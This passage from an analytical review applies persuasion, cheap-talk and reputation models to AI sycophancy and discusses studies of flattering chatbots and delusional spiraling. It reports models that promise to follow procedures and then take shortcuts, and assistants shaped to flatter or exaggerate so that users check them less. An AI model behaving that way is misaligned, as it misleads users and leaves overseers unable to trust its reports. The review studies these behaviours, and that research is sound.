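Both papers also assume that the user knows the policy. As Cheng and Reshidi point out, a user who sees one answer can't see the distribution it came from, so she can judge that answer against the ones the model would have given in other cases only if she knows the policy.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues take the opposite view and treat language models as cheap talkers, because models usually answer after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a policy that an outsider has verified. The first reason is weak, and the second is much harder to answer. Answering after seeing the input is compatible with commitment, since a prosecutor who chooses a forensic test in advance is committed even though the laboratory reports after examining the evidence.

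Fixing a policy permanently does not commit the company if nobody outside can see it. Suppose doubtful users believe that the assistant calls 3/7 of unsound plans sound. If the company has in fact trained it to call every plan sound, they still think "sound" means an even chance that the plan is sound, and approval is 100% instead of 60%. The company would have the same temptation under any policy that users trusted enough to act on. Users who understand this stop trusting the word, and the outcome is the same as in cheap talk, even if the company never changes the weights again.

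After users have worked out how an assistant behaves, retraining can make what they learned out of date. Almost overnight, the GPT-4o update changed how much ChatGPT flattered people, and the update's withdrawal changed it again within days.

Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model doesn't account for how each additional false "sound" lowers users' trust in all the others. It therefore doesn't stop at 3/7, and in the script example it ends up calling every plan sound. A company could behave like Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender only if it compared finished models by the approval of users who had had time to learn each model's habits. A brief trial before release, like the one OpenAI ran for the GPT-4o update, measures how people react before they have learned those habits.

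Deployed assistants differ in how well they meet the two requirements.

| How the user reaches the model | Does the policy stay fixed? | Can users know it? |
|---|---|---|
| She runs downloaded weights herself | Yes, until she changes the weights or the settings | Anyone can measure it by repeated testing |
| She asks for a dated version on the company's servers | Only while the company leaves it alone | Outsiders can measure it, under the instructions and settings that they tried |
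| She uses a chat app that the company updates | No | Only with a delay |
| She uses a chat app that remembers past conversations | No, and it also varies with her own history | Other people's tests may not apply to her |

Many models stay fixed for a while, but hardly any user knows the policy in the sense that the theory requires. Even a user who had downloaded the weights would need to know how often the model approves unsound scripts of the kind she writes, and to measure that she would need many scripts whose faults she already knew. A company's published rules of behaviour describe what it intends and don't give this frequency.

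Kamenica and Gentzkow's real-world examples have an outside check that ordinary chatbot answers lack. Major medical journals consider publishing a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. For a chat app that changes without notice, cheap talk is the better starting point, and the persuasion model gives an upper limit on what the company could gain.

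### The Compliance Gap

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) argues that approval training nevertheless produces the kind of speech that Bayesian persuasion describes. The evidence comes from experiments in which models were supposed to follow a procedure, such as opening fifty files one at a time. Under the plainest of four prompts, six models agreed to follow the procedure in at least 90% of sessions but complied in none of 60. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to comply in all ten of its sessions and took the shortcut each time.

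Shin also gave nine people the text of 29 items without the logs of what the model had done. They hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their majority verdict was wrong on all 15 items in which the model had complied. Language models acting as judges averaged 40% to 53% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three categories. An automatic check of the logs was right at least 95% of the time.

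Shin considers a babbling interpretation but prefers Bayesian persuasion, under which the model "is not babbling, it is succeeding at the persuasion task". The reward depends on the text and not on the behaviour, so training selects whatever text makes users believe that the model complied. Even a perfectly rational reader can't recover what the text leaves out.

This is partly right, because a reward that depends only on the text does resemble R(q), a payoff that depends on what the reader believes and not on what is true. But suppose a rational reader knows the policy and relies on a "yes" only when it is at least as likely to be true as false. She can be persuaded only if at least half of the yeses are true. In the default sessions none were. A reader who knew this would not believe any promise and would learn nothing from one, which is what babbling means. In the theory, an optimal persuader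 admits failure fairly often, because those admissions make its "yes" worth believing.

The raters' results don't support successful persuasion either. If the text had convinced people that the model complied, they should have recognised the 15 compliant cases easily, but they recognised none. The mathematical argument that text can't reveal what is missing from it also applies to babbling. None of Shin's experiments compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't establish that approval taught the models to promise.

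Compliance varied a great deal, so comparing sessions could provide better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the procedure in every session whose prompt mentioned a deadline or forbade reading the files in a batch. If models promise more often in sessions where they go on to comply, their promises carry information and the persuasion reading becomes plausible. If they promise equally often whether or not they comply, they are babbling, however convincing they sound. Shin's setting also differs from Kamenica and Gentzkow's because the model decides whether its promise comes true, while the prosecutor doesn't decide whether the defendant is guilty.

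A promise made regardless of the truth may still persuade people who take it at face value. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of influence *framing* and adds it to the persuasion model. Framing is wording that the sender chooses before it knows the state and that shifts the receiver's prior without giving her any evidence. She then updates on the sender's messages by Bayes' rule, but from the wrong prior.

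In the script example, suppose that a warm and encouraging tone raises the doubtful user's prior that a plan is sound from 0.3 to 0.4, although still only 30% of plans are sound. The assistant can now call up to 2/3 of unsound plans sound, and she will still act on its word. Approval rises from 60% to 77%. She believes that a plan it calls sound has an even chance of being sound, but the true figure is 39%, and she is right only 53% of the time. She would now do better to ignore the assistant, whereas persuasion without the framing left her no worse off than having no assistant.

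## Reputation and the user's habits of checking

In the games so far, the assistant's reward depended on what the user came to believe about her plan. A company also cares what she believes about its assistant, because she will take her questions elsewhere if she decides it is unreliable. She can judge its reliability only indirectly, by asking whether a good source would have given such an answer or by checking the answer against something else.

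Economists have mostly found that wanting to look reliable gives a sender a reason to depart from the truth. The sender gains by giving whatever answer a better source would be more likely to give. Depending on the setting, that can mean agreeing with the receiver, finding fault or exaggerating.

### Yes-men and suspected flatterers

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies firms that want workers to put in effort but can judge them only by a supervisor's opinion. Agreeing with the supervisor makes a worker look diligent, so he biases his reports towards what he thinks the supervisor believes. A person who rates an assistant's answer against her own rough idea of the truth creates the same incentive. If her opinion is right on average and the assistant has no information about it, its honest estimate is also its best guess at her opinion. Once her question reveals what she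 thinks, the honest estimate and the best guess differ, and the assistant earns more reward for matching her opinion.

Prendergast finds that firms may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports.

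An adviser may also lie to avoid looking biased. Suppose a user thinks her assistant is equally likely to be honest or a flatterer that calls every plan sound. Suppose also that half of all plans are sound and the assistant judges plans correctly 80% of the time. If an honest assistant always reported its judgment, an answer of "unsound" would prove that the assistant was honest. An answer of "sound" would lower the user's confidence in its honesty from 50% to 17% if the plan then failed, and to 44% even if the plan succeeded.

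*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an honest adviser who wants exactly what the receiver wants and values her reputation only because she will have more advice to give later. Even so, she has a reason not to call some plans "sound" when they look sound to her. Her holding back makes the word stronger evidence that an adviser is a flatterer, and less persuasive, so the flatterer also has less reason to use it. If later advice matters enough to the honest adviser, the only equilibrium is babbling.

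Concern for reputation also has benefits in Morris's model, because it restrains the flatterer and helps the receiver learn what kind of adviser she has. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice. A company anxious to avoid another episode like the GPT-4o update could train its assistant into the honest adviser's bad habit of finding fault with good scripts to show that it doesn't flatter.

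### When agreement looks competent

Agreeing with someone can also make a source look competent, as Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media bias and reputation* (2006). In Cheng and Reshidi's summary of that model, a high-quality source always reports the true state, while a low-quality source has a noisy signal and can choose what to say.

Suppose the low-quality source's noisy signal is right 80% of the time. The confident user's plans are sound 70% of the time, so the high-quality source says "sound" 70% of the time. The low-quality source, if it reports its signal truthfully, says "sound" only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the user started with even odds, hearing "sound" therefore raises her probability that the source is high-quality slightly, to 53%, and hearing "unsound" lowers it to 44%.

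If she can't check, the low-quality source gains by saying "sound" more often, until it also says so 70% of the time. To reach that rate, it reverses about a fifth of its unfavourable verdicts. With the doubtful user it would reverse favourable verdicts instead, so each user hears her own view more often than the evidence warrants.

Honesty becomes easier if the user later learns how the plan turned out. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that, with two states, an expert who doesn't know her own ability can report truthfully in equilibrium as long as her signal is more accurate than the prior. An 80% accurate signal meets this condition for both of our users, but not for a user who is already 90% sure that her plan is sound. An expert who saw "unsound" would still think that plan had a 69% chance of being sound. She would say "sound" whatever she saw, in order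 to be proved right, and the user would learn nothing from the report.

### When boldness looks competent

Numerical answers make honesty harder. Suppose a user asks how many records her script will change. She expects 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. The assistant's reading of the code, taken alone, suggests 1,200. If that reading is as precise as her prior, the honest estimate is 1,100, halfway between the two.

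*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows why an expert would shade her forecast towards what everyone already expected. The market sees her forecast and later the true figure, and it takes a private signal close to the truth as a sign of talent. If the market expected honest forecasts, it would infer from a forecast of 1,100 that her signal was 1,200. But she thinks the truth is around 1,100, so she forecasts 1,050 to make the market believe her signal was 1,100.

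A market that understands this won't take the forecast at face value, and honest reporting isn't an equilibrium. Equilibrium forecasts are unbiased but vague. In one equilibrium, the expert says only whether her signal was above or below the prior mean.

The incentive reverses if the expert knows how good she is. Better experts put more weight on their signals, so their honest estimates vary more around the prior, and a bold forecast suggests talent. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that such an expert would exaggerate if listeners expected her to report her honest estimate. A winner-take-all contest among many forecasters also produces exaggeration, because a correct forecast far from the consensus has fewer rivals for the prize. With the numbers above, each forecaster in the contest would put a weight of 0.62 on her own signal instead of 0.5, and our expert would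 forecast 1,124.

Both kinds of distortion depend on how the audience draws its conclusions. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the expert would do best to report her honest estimate if the market could commit in advance to scoring each forecast by the size of its error. Laboratory subjects respond to some of these incentives. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people paid for appearing well informed reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed the reports were truthful.

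### A model less reliable than advertised

A company that advertises its assistant's excellent mathematics score knows that the assistant may be much weaker on tax law, but a user with a tax question doesn't. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company wants to hide this gap in ability and gains nothing from agreement itself.

The user and the company share a normal prior about some quantity. The assistant receives a noisy signal of it, and its honest estimate puts weight β on the signal and 1 − β on the prior. Cheng and Reshidi call β the *domain precision*, β_L, when it reflects the assistant's actual performance on the topic, and the *advertised precision*, β_H, when it reflects the performance the company claims. An assistant with precision β_H always reports its honest estimate. The company chooses how an assistant with precision β_L turns its estimates into answers, and the user knows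 this policy but not which assistant she has.

Their main example sets β_L at 0.3 and β_H at 0.97. Applied to the question about records, those values give the following figures.

| | As advertised (0.97) | Actual (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate when the code alone suggests 1,200 | 1,194 | 1,060 |
| Standard deviation of honest estimates around 1,000 | 98 | 55 |
| Standard deviation of the truth around an honest estimate | 17 | 84 |

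The user can therefore detect the weaker assistant in two ways. Its honest answers cluster too closely around what she already thought, and when she checks one, it tends to be further from the truth than a stronger assistant's would be.

Let t be the distance of the assistant's own estimate from the user's expectation, and r the distance of the answer it gives. She checks an answer with probability α, which may depend on r, and a check reveals the truth. The company wants to minimise the average loss in her log odds that the assistant is as good as advertised:

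loss = D(Q, P_H) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r − t)²] / (2v_H).

D(Q, P_H) is the relative entropy between the distribution of the assistant's answers, Q, and that of an assistant as good as advertised, P_H. It measures how well a user who knows the policy can distinguish the two assistants by their pattern of answers, before checking any answer.

D₀, the average damage from checking an honest answer, is about 9.6 here, equivalent to dividing her odds by about 15,000. It is so large because an error of 84 records is almost five times the advertised assistant's typical error.

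Here v_H is the variance of the truth around the advertised assistant's estimate. The last term is the extra loss from checking a distorted answer, and it grows with the square of the distortion. If she checks the answer, a distortion of 10 records adds 0.17 to the loss, and a distortion of one record adds 0.0017.

Because tiny distortions barely lower the company's payoff, honesty could be optimal only if checking exactly cancelled the gain from imitation at every possible answer, leaving the company no reason to move any answer in either direction. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking can do this. The advertised assistant gives answers far from the user's expectation more often than an honest weak assistant does, and the ratio between the two frequencies grows without limit as the answers get further away. But the damage from checking an honest answer can't exceed D₀.

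### Checking every answer equally often

If the user checks every answer with the same probability a, the company can't avoid checks by changing its answers. It can only make them look more like the advertised assistant's, which means making them bolder. The best policy multiplies every departure from her expectation by the same factor k, which solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H) × k = a × β_L/(1 − β_H) × (k − 1).

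The left side is what a little more stretching gains through imitation, and the right side is what it loses when she checks. At k = 1 the loss is zero and the gain is positive, so k always exceeds 1.

| Share of answers the user checks | Factor k | Answer when the honest estimate is 1,060 | Increase in her average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1,108 | 27% |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 1,071 | 1.5% |
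| All | 1.06 | 1,064 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the user believes the answers as stated. If she knew the policy and that she had the weaker assistant, she could divide out the factor and recover its honest estimate. Cheng and Reshidi conclude that checking every answer equally "only trades flattery for exaggeration". That is true, but in this example the exaggeration does less harm than the flattery. Even occasional checks at a constant rate remove most of the harm.

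This result is the opposite of Gentzkow and Shapiro's, although in both models the weaker source imitates the better one. With two possible states, a source that makes random errors would otherwise name the more likely state less often than a good source does, so it imitates a good source by conforming to the prior. When answers are estimates, a weak source would otherwise stay too close to the prior, so it imitates a good source by exaggerating. A user might see both behaviors from one assistant, depending on whether she asks it for a verdict or a number.

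### Checking surprises more often

People may well accept an answer that matches what they expected, and check more carefully when it doesn't. Unexpected answers then have a drawback for the company, because they attract checks that would expose a weaker assistant's mistakes.

As a result, the company now wants answers distributed like the advertised assistant's, P_H, but with each answer discounted by the factor e^(−D₀α). In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the user never checks an answer that exactly matches her expectation. In the records example, she would check about 2% of answers that are 10 records away from her expectation, 15% at 30 records and 23% at 50, and the rate levels off at 25%. At 25%, the discount reduces an answer's weight to about an eleventh.

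When the user checks a constant quarter of answers, the target contains just over half as many answers right at her expectation as honest reporting would produce, so the company moves answers away from her expectation. Under the surprise-based rule, the target contains about 2.4 times as many as honest reporting would produce, so the company moves most answers towards it. The best policy is then sycophantic for about 85% of the assistant's estimates, those within roughly 77 records of what she expected, including the estimate of 1,060. Beyond that range the assistant exaggerates, because the probability of a check has stopped rising and a bolder answer has little further downside.

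Where the assistant flatters the user depends on where the probability of a check rises steeply. If she ignored small surprises and became suspicious only of larger ones, the assistant would exaggerate near her expectation, flatter her at moderate distances from it and exaggerate again further out. Cheng and Reshidi also prove that over any fixed range where the probability of a check rises, the best policy becomes sycophantic throughout once the advertised precision is high enough.

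### Differences between topics

The theory predicts that sycophancy varies with the topic even if users' tastes don't. If domain precision is fixed and advertised precision approaches 1, sycophancy spreads to almost every estimate in the range where users check more as answers get more surprising. If advertised precision is fixed instead, sycophancy disappears at both extremes of domain precision. An assistant nearly as good as advertised has little shortfall to conceal. An honest assistant that knows almost nothing would reveal its ignorance by repeating the user's expectation nearly every time, so the company spreads its answers out. Sycophancy should therefore be most common at intermediate levels of domain precision, and the gap between advertised and actual performance isn't enough to predict it.

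If the advertised precision is high enough, the assistant's answers shift further towards the user, on average, on whichever of two topics has the larger remaining uncertainty relative to the spread of the assistant's honest estimates. This ratio of variances is (1 − β_L)/β_L, where β_L is the domain precision. It is 2.3 at a precision of 0.3 and 0.67 at 0.6. Shifts are measured relative to the same spread, and the comparison assumes that users check equally surprising answers equally often on both topics.

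Cheng and Reshidi cite Çelebi and colleagues (2026), who found that models adopted a wrong answer from a self-declared expert more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. But an honest assistant would also defer more where it knows less. In the records example, the weaker assistant's honest answer of 1,060 is much closer to the user's 1,000 than the advertised assistant's 1,194 is. The weaker assistant's answer isn't sycophantic by Cheng and Reshidi's definition. A test therefore has to compare each answer with what the assistant's own information supports, given what the user has said, rather than simply count agreements.

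An experiment could distinguish this theory from one based on a taste for agreement. Researchers could train copies of the same model to maximise simulated users' confidence in its reliability. Some copies would face users who check a random quarter of answers, and others would face users who mainly check surprising ones. Cheng and Reshidi's theory predicts that the first group will exaggerate and the second will flatter. If the copies were instead rewarded for agreement, both groups should flatter. Companies could also check their records to see whether users open citations more often after surprising answers. Cheng and Reshidi's theory depends on this pattern, which they assume without measuring.

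### How much rests on the assumptions

The company is assumed to commit to a policy that users know, though few chat apps come close to meeting this condition. The assumption matters here because it limits exaggeration. If a user instead believed that any assistant would report honestly, a report of exactly 1,000 would nearly halve her odds that the assistant was as good as advertised, while a report of 1,200 would multiply them by more than 50. Without checks, a company facing such users would have no reason to stop at a factor of 1.80.

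Checking surprising answers more often isn't obviously sensible either. If assistants report honestly, a surprising answer is more likely to come from the reliable one, so it leaves less uncertainty for a check to resolve. Cheng and Reshidi show that a rational user who only wants an accurate estimate would check surprising answers less often. Checking them more often is rational only if the stakes rise with surprise faster than the uncertainty falls. This might be the case for an employee whose boss blames her only for mistakes caused by departing from the usual practice. Users could also learn that the assistant flatters them and begin to check the answers they like, but the model holds their habits fixed.

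The payoff in log odds penalizes the assistant very heavily for being caught. Cheng and Reshidi justify it with a user who gathers evidence over many questions and leaves once she is convinced that the assistant is worse than advertised. That argument works best when each answer changes her mind only a little. In their example, an average check would take a user from 99% confidence to below 1%, and she would probably leave at once. It would then hardly matter how badly the answer failed, so the penalty for distortion would be weaker than the formula suggests. The assistant would still have an incentive to avoid checks.

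The result also depends on the advertised assistant being honest, because its honesty gives the weaker one a fixed pattern to imitate. But the same company trains the assistant for every topic, and if it adjusted the answers on its strong topics too, the pattern would change. The result also assumes that the company knows how weak its assistant is on each topic and trains it to answer accordingly. A company that didn't know might behave more like Ottaviani and Sørensen's uncertain forecasters, who lean towards the prior even though the market always learns the truth.

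In this model the user's prior is correct, so their expectation is right on average. But the worst cases of real sycophancy involve users who are badly wrong, and the theory is little help in estimating how much flattery would harm them.

### What this means for explanations based on ratings

Most accounts of sycophancy assume that raters prefer agreement. Cheng and Reshidi argue that the incentive they describe would remain even if training stopped rewarding agreement, because the company would still gain from answers that users don't scrutinize. If they are right, a developer could use raters who have no preference for flattery and still end up with an assistant that flatters.

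A user's checking habits can also skew her ratings. Suppose she gives a thumbs-down only when she catches a mistake, and one answer in five is wrong whether or not it agrees with her. If she checks 5% of the answers that agree with her and 25% of those that disagree, she catches mistakes in 1% of the first group and 5% of the second. Her approval rate is therefore four percentage points higher for answers that agree with her. A reward model trained on her ratings would learn to favour agreement, and she would appear to prefer it to a researcher looking at the data.

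The remedies differ, however. If raters like flattery, asking them to check more won't necessarily change what they reward. If they merely check selectively, the developer can have them verify randomly chosen answers, and the four-point gap disappears. A penalty on agreement, like the one Shapira and colleagues propose, could cancel the ratings advantage from either cause. But a company could still choose between finished models by how many users stay, and users who check only surprising answers would still be more likely to leave the model that surprises them.

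Yang and colleagues found that small open models were almost as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Neither explanation easily accounts for this. Reputation could have influenced the example answers those models learned to imitate, but there is no evidence yet that it did.

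## How far users discount what they are told

A user who knows how the assistant answers can correct for its flattery. She may still learn little from the answers, but they can't mislead her on average. Users who expect too little flattery can be misled on average.

### Slant that users expect

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, model an assistant that has a private signal s of the right answer and can see which way the user leans. It shifts its message by a slant β in the direction d of her leaning, where d is +1 or −1:

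message = s + β × d.

A user who expects a slant of β̂ subtracts it, then combines the result with her prior:

estimate = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × (message − β̂ × d),

where w is the weight she gives to the assistant's information. The slant moves her estimate by w × (β − β̂) towards her leaning, so only the part she didn't expect misleads her.

Suppose two users ask how many records the same script will change. One expects 1,100 and the other expects 900. The assistant's signal is 1,000, and each user gives the signal and her prior equal weight.

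| Slant | Messages | Estimates if users expect the slant | Estimates if users expect none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,050 and 950 | 1,050 and 950 |
| 40 | 1,040 and 960 | 1,050 and 950 | 1,070 and 930 |
| 100 | 1,100 and 900 | 1,050 and 950 | 1,100 and 900 |
| 150 | 1,150 and 850 | 1,050 and 950 | 1,125 and 875 |

If users expect the slant, its size doesn't change how much they benefit from the assistant. Users who expect no slant still end up closer together than they started if the slant is less than half the original gap between them.

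Users who know the average slant can subtract it without losing information, but unpredictable variation around that average acts like noise in the signal. Suppose the users' priors and the assistant's signal all have a standard deviation of 100 records. If the slant also varies by that much from one assistant to the next, a careful user lowers the weight on the message from 1/2 to 1/3. The gap between the two users then shrinks from 200 to 133, instead of to 100.

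In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the assistant's payoff rises when its message is agreeable, falls when it misreports its signal, and doesn't depend on how users respond, so the model isn't one of cheap talk. If the payoff did depend on users' responses, the assistant would have an incentive to add more slant as soon as users began to discount it.

### Credulous users in the audience

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows where that escalation can stop. The sender has an upward bias, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, but some receivers may be credulous and take every message literally, while the others know the sender's strategy.

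In a simple case of their model, the assistant wants each user's estimate to be b above the truth, and its loss grows with the square of any departure from that. A share α of users is credulous. Suppose the assistant always reports c more than the truth. The credulous users' estimates are then c − b above what it wants, while the others subtract c and end up b below what it wants. Exaggerating a little more raises both groups' estimates equally, so the assistant has no reason to change its report when

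α × (c − b) = (1 − α) × b, which gives c = b/α.

If b is 20 records and a quarter of users are credulous, the assistant adds 80 to every report. The other three quarters subtract the 80 and learn the exact truth, which was impossible under cheap talk with any upward bias. The credulous users overestimate by 80, which is more than the assistant would like. Exaggerating further would push their estimates even higher, so the assistant limits its exaggeration, and its reports stay informative for everyone else.

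The formula also implies that educating users can increase the average squared error. If half of the credulous users learn to decode the reports, α falls to 1/8 and a retrained assistant adds 160 instead of 80. Half as many users are fooled, but each error is twice as large, so the average squared error across all users doubles.

These results hold only if the scale has no upper limit. On a scale with a maximum, such as a percentage or a star rating, the assistant eventually reaches a point where it can't exaggerate any further. Kartik and colleagues note that there is then an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the truth only up to some point below the maximum.

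Credulous users can also give the company a reason to keep its bias. In ordinary cheap talk, bias only hurts the sender, so the company would gain by removing it. If some users are credulous, however, the company can profit from misleading them. Kartik and colleagues use this argument to support rules that separate a bank's research from its investment banking. Such rules protect naive investors and leave sophisticated ones no worse off, since they could decode the advice anyway.

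### Conversations that feed on themselves

Repeated exchanges add a problem, because what the user says next depends on what the assistant has just told her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) set out to explain reports of people who became certain of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations. The Human Line Project, a campaign group, had documented almost 300 such cases.

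In their model there are two hypotheses, one true and one false, and the user starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She picks each hypothesis with the probability that she currently gives it.
2. The assistant sees two facts, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability 0.6.
3. With probability π the assistant is sycophantic and gives the reply that best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
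4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

An assistant that fabricates can misreport a fact when it is being sycophantic, while one that selects facts can only choose which of the two true facts to report.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis.

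A *naive* user assumes that the assistant is impartial. Each reply therefore multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favor of the opinion it supports, and she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after twelve more replies for it than against it. When she states the false opinion, an impartial assistant supports it 40% of the time. A fact-selecting sycophant supports it whenever at least one of the two facts points that way, which happens 64% of the time, and a fabricating sycophant always supports it.

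If the user is already nearly convinced of the falsehood, further conversation with a fabricating assistant will on average strengthen her belief when more than a sixth of its replies are sycophantic. For a fact-selecting assistant, the threshold is about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier measurement that suggests a sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading models.

The model's settings imply the following chances that a naive user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, if the conversation can go on indefinitely.

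| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Fabricating assistant | Fact-selecting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

An *informed* user knows how the assistant chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts with a uniform prior on this rate, π, and updates it as she reads the replies. If she became certain that every reply was sycophantic, she would ignore a fabricating assistant, because it would agree with her whether she was right or wrong.

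The user could still learn from an assistant that selects which facts to report. Its agreement would change her odds by a factor of only 1.31, since it needs just one supportive fact out of two. Its disagreement would change them by a factor of 2.25 because, by the logic of unravelling, she can infer that it had no supportive fact to report and that both facts point the other way.

The simulations gave these results, where the baseline is the rate with an impartial assistant.

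| User | Fabricating assistant | Fact-selecting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Rises from near zero to 50%, and is above the baseline even at π = 0.1 | Lower, but still rises with π and is above the baseline even at π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Much lower. Above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declines from 0.6 | Lower than for the naive user. Rises with π and is above the baseline from 0.2 |

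Chandra and colleagues also tried an assistant that invented replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users less often than the fabricating sycophant at every level of π above zero, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that done by the false facts. For the informed user, the sycophant that selected true facts was more dangerous than the one that fabricated them. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for her to detect.

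### How often an informed user can be fooled

The paper correctly concludes that even a fully rational, informed user remains vulnerable, but her rationality tightly limits how vulnerable she can be.

Call the false hypothesis A, and consider every conversation in which she becomes at least 99% sure of A, across all the cases that she thought possible at the start. If she is right about how the assistant works, A must be true in at least 99% of these conversations. Therefore

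P(she reaches 99% and A is false) ≤ (1/99) × P(she reaches 99% and A is true) ≤ (1/99) × P(A is true).

She started at even odds, so P(A is true) equals P(A is false). Dividing both sides by it gives

P(she reaches 99%, given that A is false) ≤ 1/99, or about 1.01%.

The 1.01% limit holds for conversations of any length, whether the assistant fabricates information or selects it. It applies to the average over the user's prior on π, so the rate can exceed 1.01% at some levels of sycophancy only if it is lower at others.

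Chandra and colleagues plot the informed user's rates on a different scale from the naive user's. If her model of the assistant matches the simulation, the eleven points on each of her two curves should average about 1% or less. Their description of the curves is consistent with this. The fabricating assistant's curve rises and then falls. The fact-selecting assistant's curve keeps rising, but if it rose in a straight line from zero, it could reach only about 2% when every reply is sycophantic. With 10,000 conversations per setting, even a difference between 0.5% and 0.8% would be statistically significant, so "significantly above the baseline" may describe a very small effect.

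The naive user's 31% and 50% are possible only because she is wrong about the assistant. Most of the danger in this model therefore comes from this mistake, and relatively little from sycophancy that the user has allowed for.

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in Bayesian persuasion. The comparison is sound, and the same argument shows why the prosecutor has more room. If someone gives a falsehood a prior probability f, her chance of ever becoming at least c sure of it is at most

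[(1 − c)/c] × [f/(1 − f)].

For the doubtful user with an unsound script, f is 0.3 and c is 1/2, so the limit is 3/7, which is also the share of unsound plans that the committed assistant called sound. Rational users are much easier to fool into acting on an even chance than into being nearly certain.

The limit protects people less if they misjudge how common sycophancy is. If a user considers the eleven levels of π equally likely but every real assistant is at the same level, her chance of being fooled could in principle be as high as 11/99, or about 11%. Someone who knows only that chatbots flatter also knows much less than the informed user in the simulations. Two of the people whose cases motivated the paper, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. We therefore can't infer from the simulations how well a warning label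 would work.

### Examples that fit the guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies a milder kind of sycophancy, in which the assistant gives evidence that would be typical if the user's stated hypothesis were true. The user treats this evidence as a sample from the real world.

They prove that if users state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, one such reply leaves their beliefs unchanged on average. The replies exactly match what users already expect, so the population gets no closer to the truth, although individual users become more certain.

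Suppose a group of confident users (p = 0.7) have long conversations with this assistant and restate their current view in each round. About 70% eventually become sure that their plans are sound and 30% become sure that their plans are unsound, whatever the scripts do. They are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if they had never asked.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The experimenters randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

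| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% | Not among the main comparisons |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12 to people who guessed "numbers that increase by two". The sequence obeyed the real rule, so the chatbot had told them nothing false. But it would have offered a sequence like that whether or not their guess was right, so a participant who understood this had no reason to become more confident. The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the confirming one.

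The discovery results are less clear than the confidence results. Confirming sequences did not produce significantly fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, and the fivefold difference between the random and uninstructed chatbots comes from an exploratory comparison. More people also dropped out of the random condition before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming condition). Still, the fivefold difference in discoveries supports the idea that a chatbot can hinder discovery merely by choosing examples that fit what people already believe.

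### Slanted advice that still informs

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment gave a more encouraging result. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 people in the United States and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing savings between a bank account and a fund, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much money to give a stranger.

For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or discussed the task for a few minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before deciding. Some talked to a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and others to one instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning.

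The baseline chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, favouring the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 standard deviations that separated them without a chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, participants also made smaller errors. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

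The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supportive considerations to 77%, and the convergence shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.03 standard deviations. Sycophancy therefore affected people's choices, but even the more sycophantic chatbot did not make them diverge.

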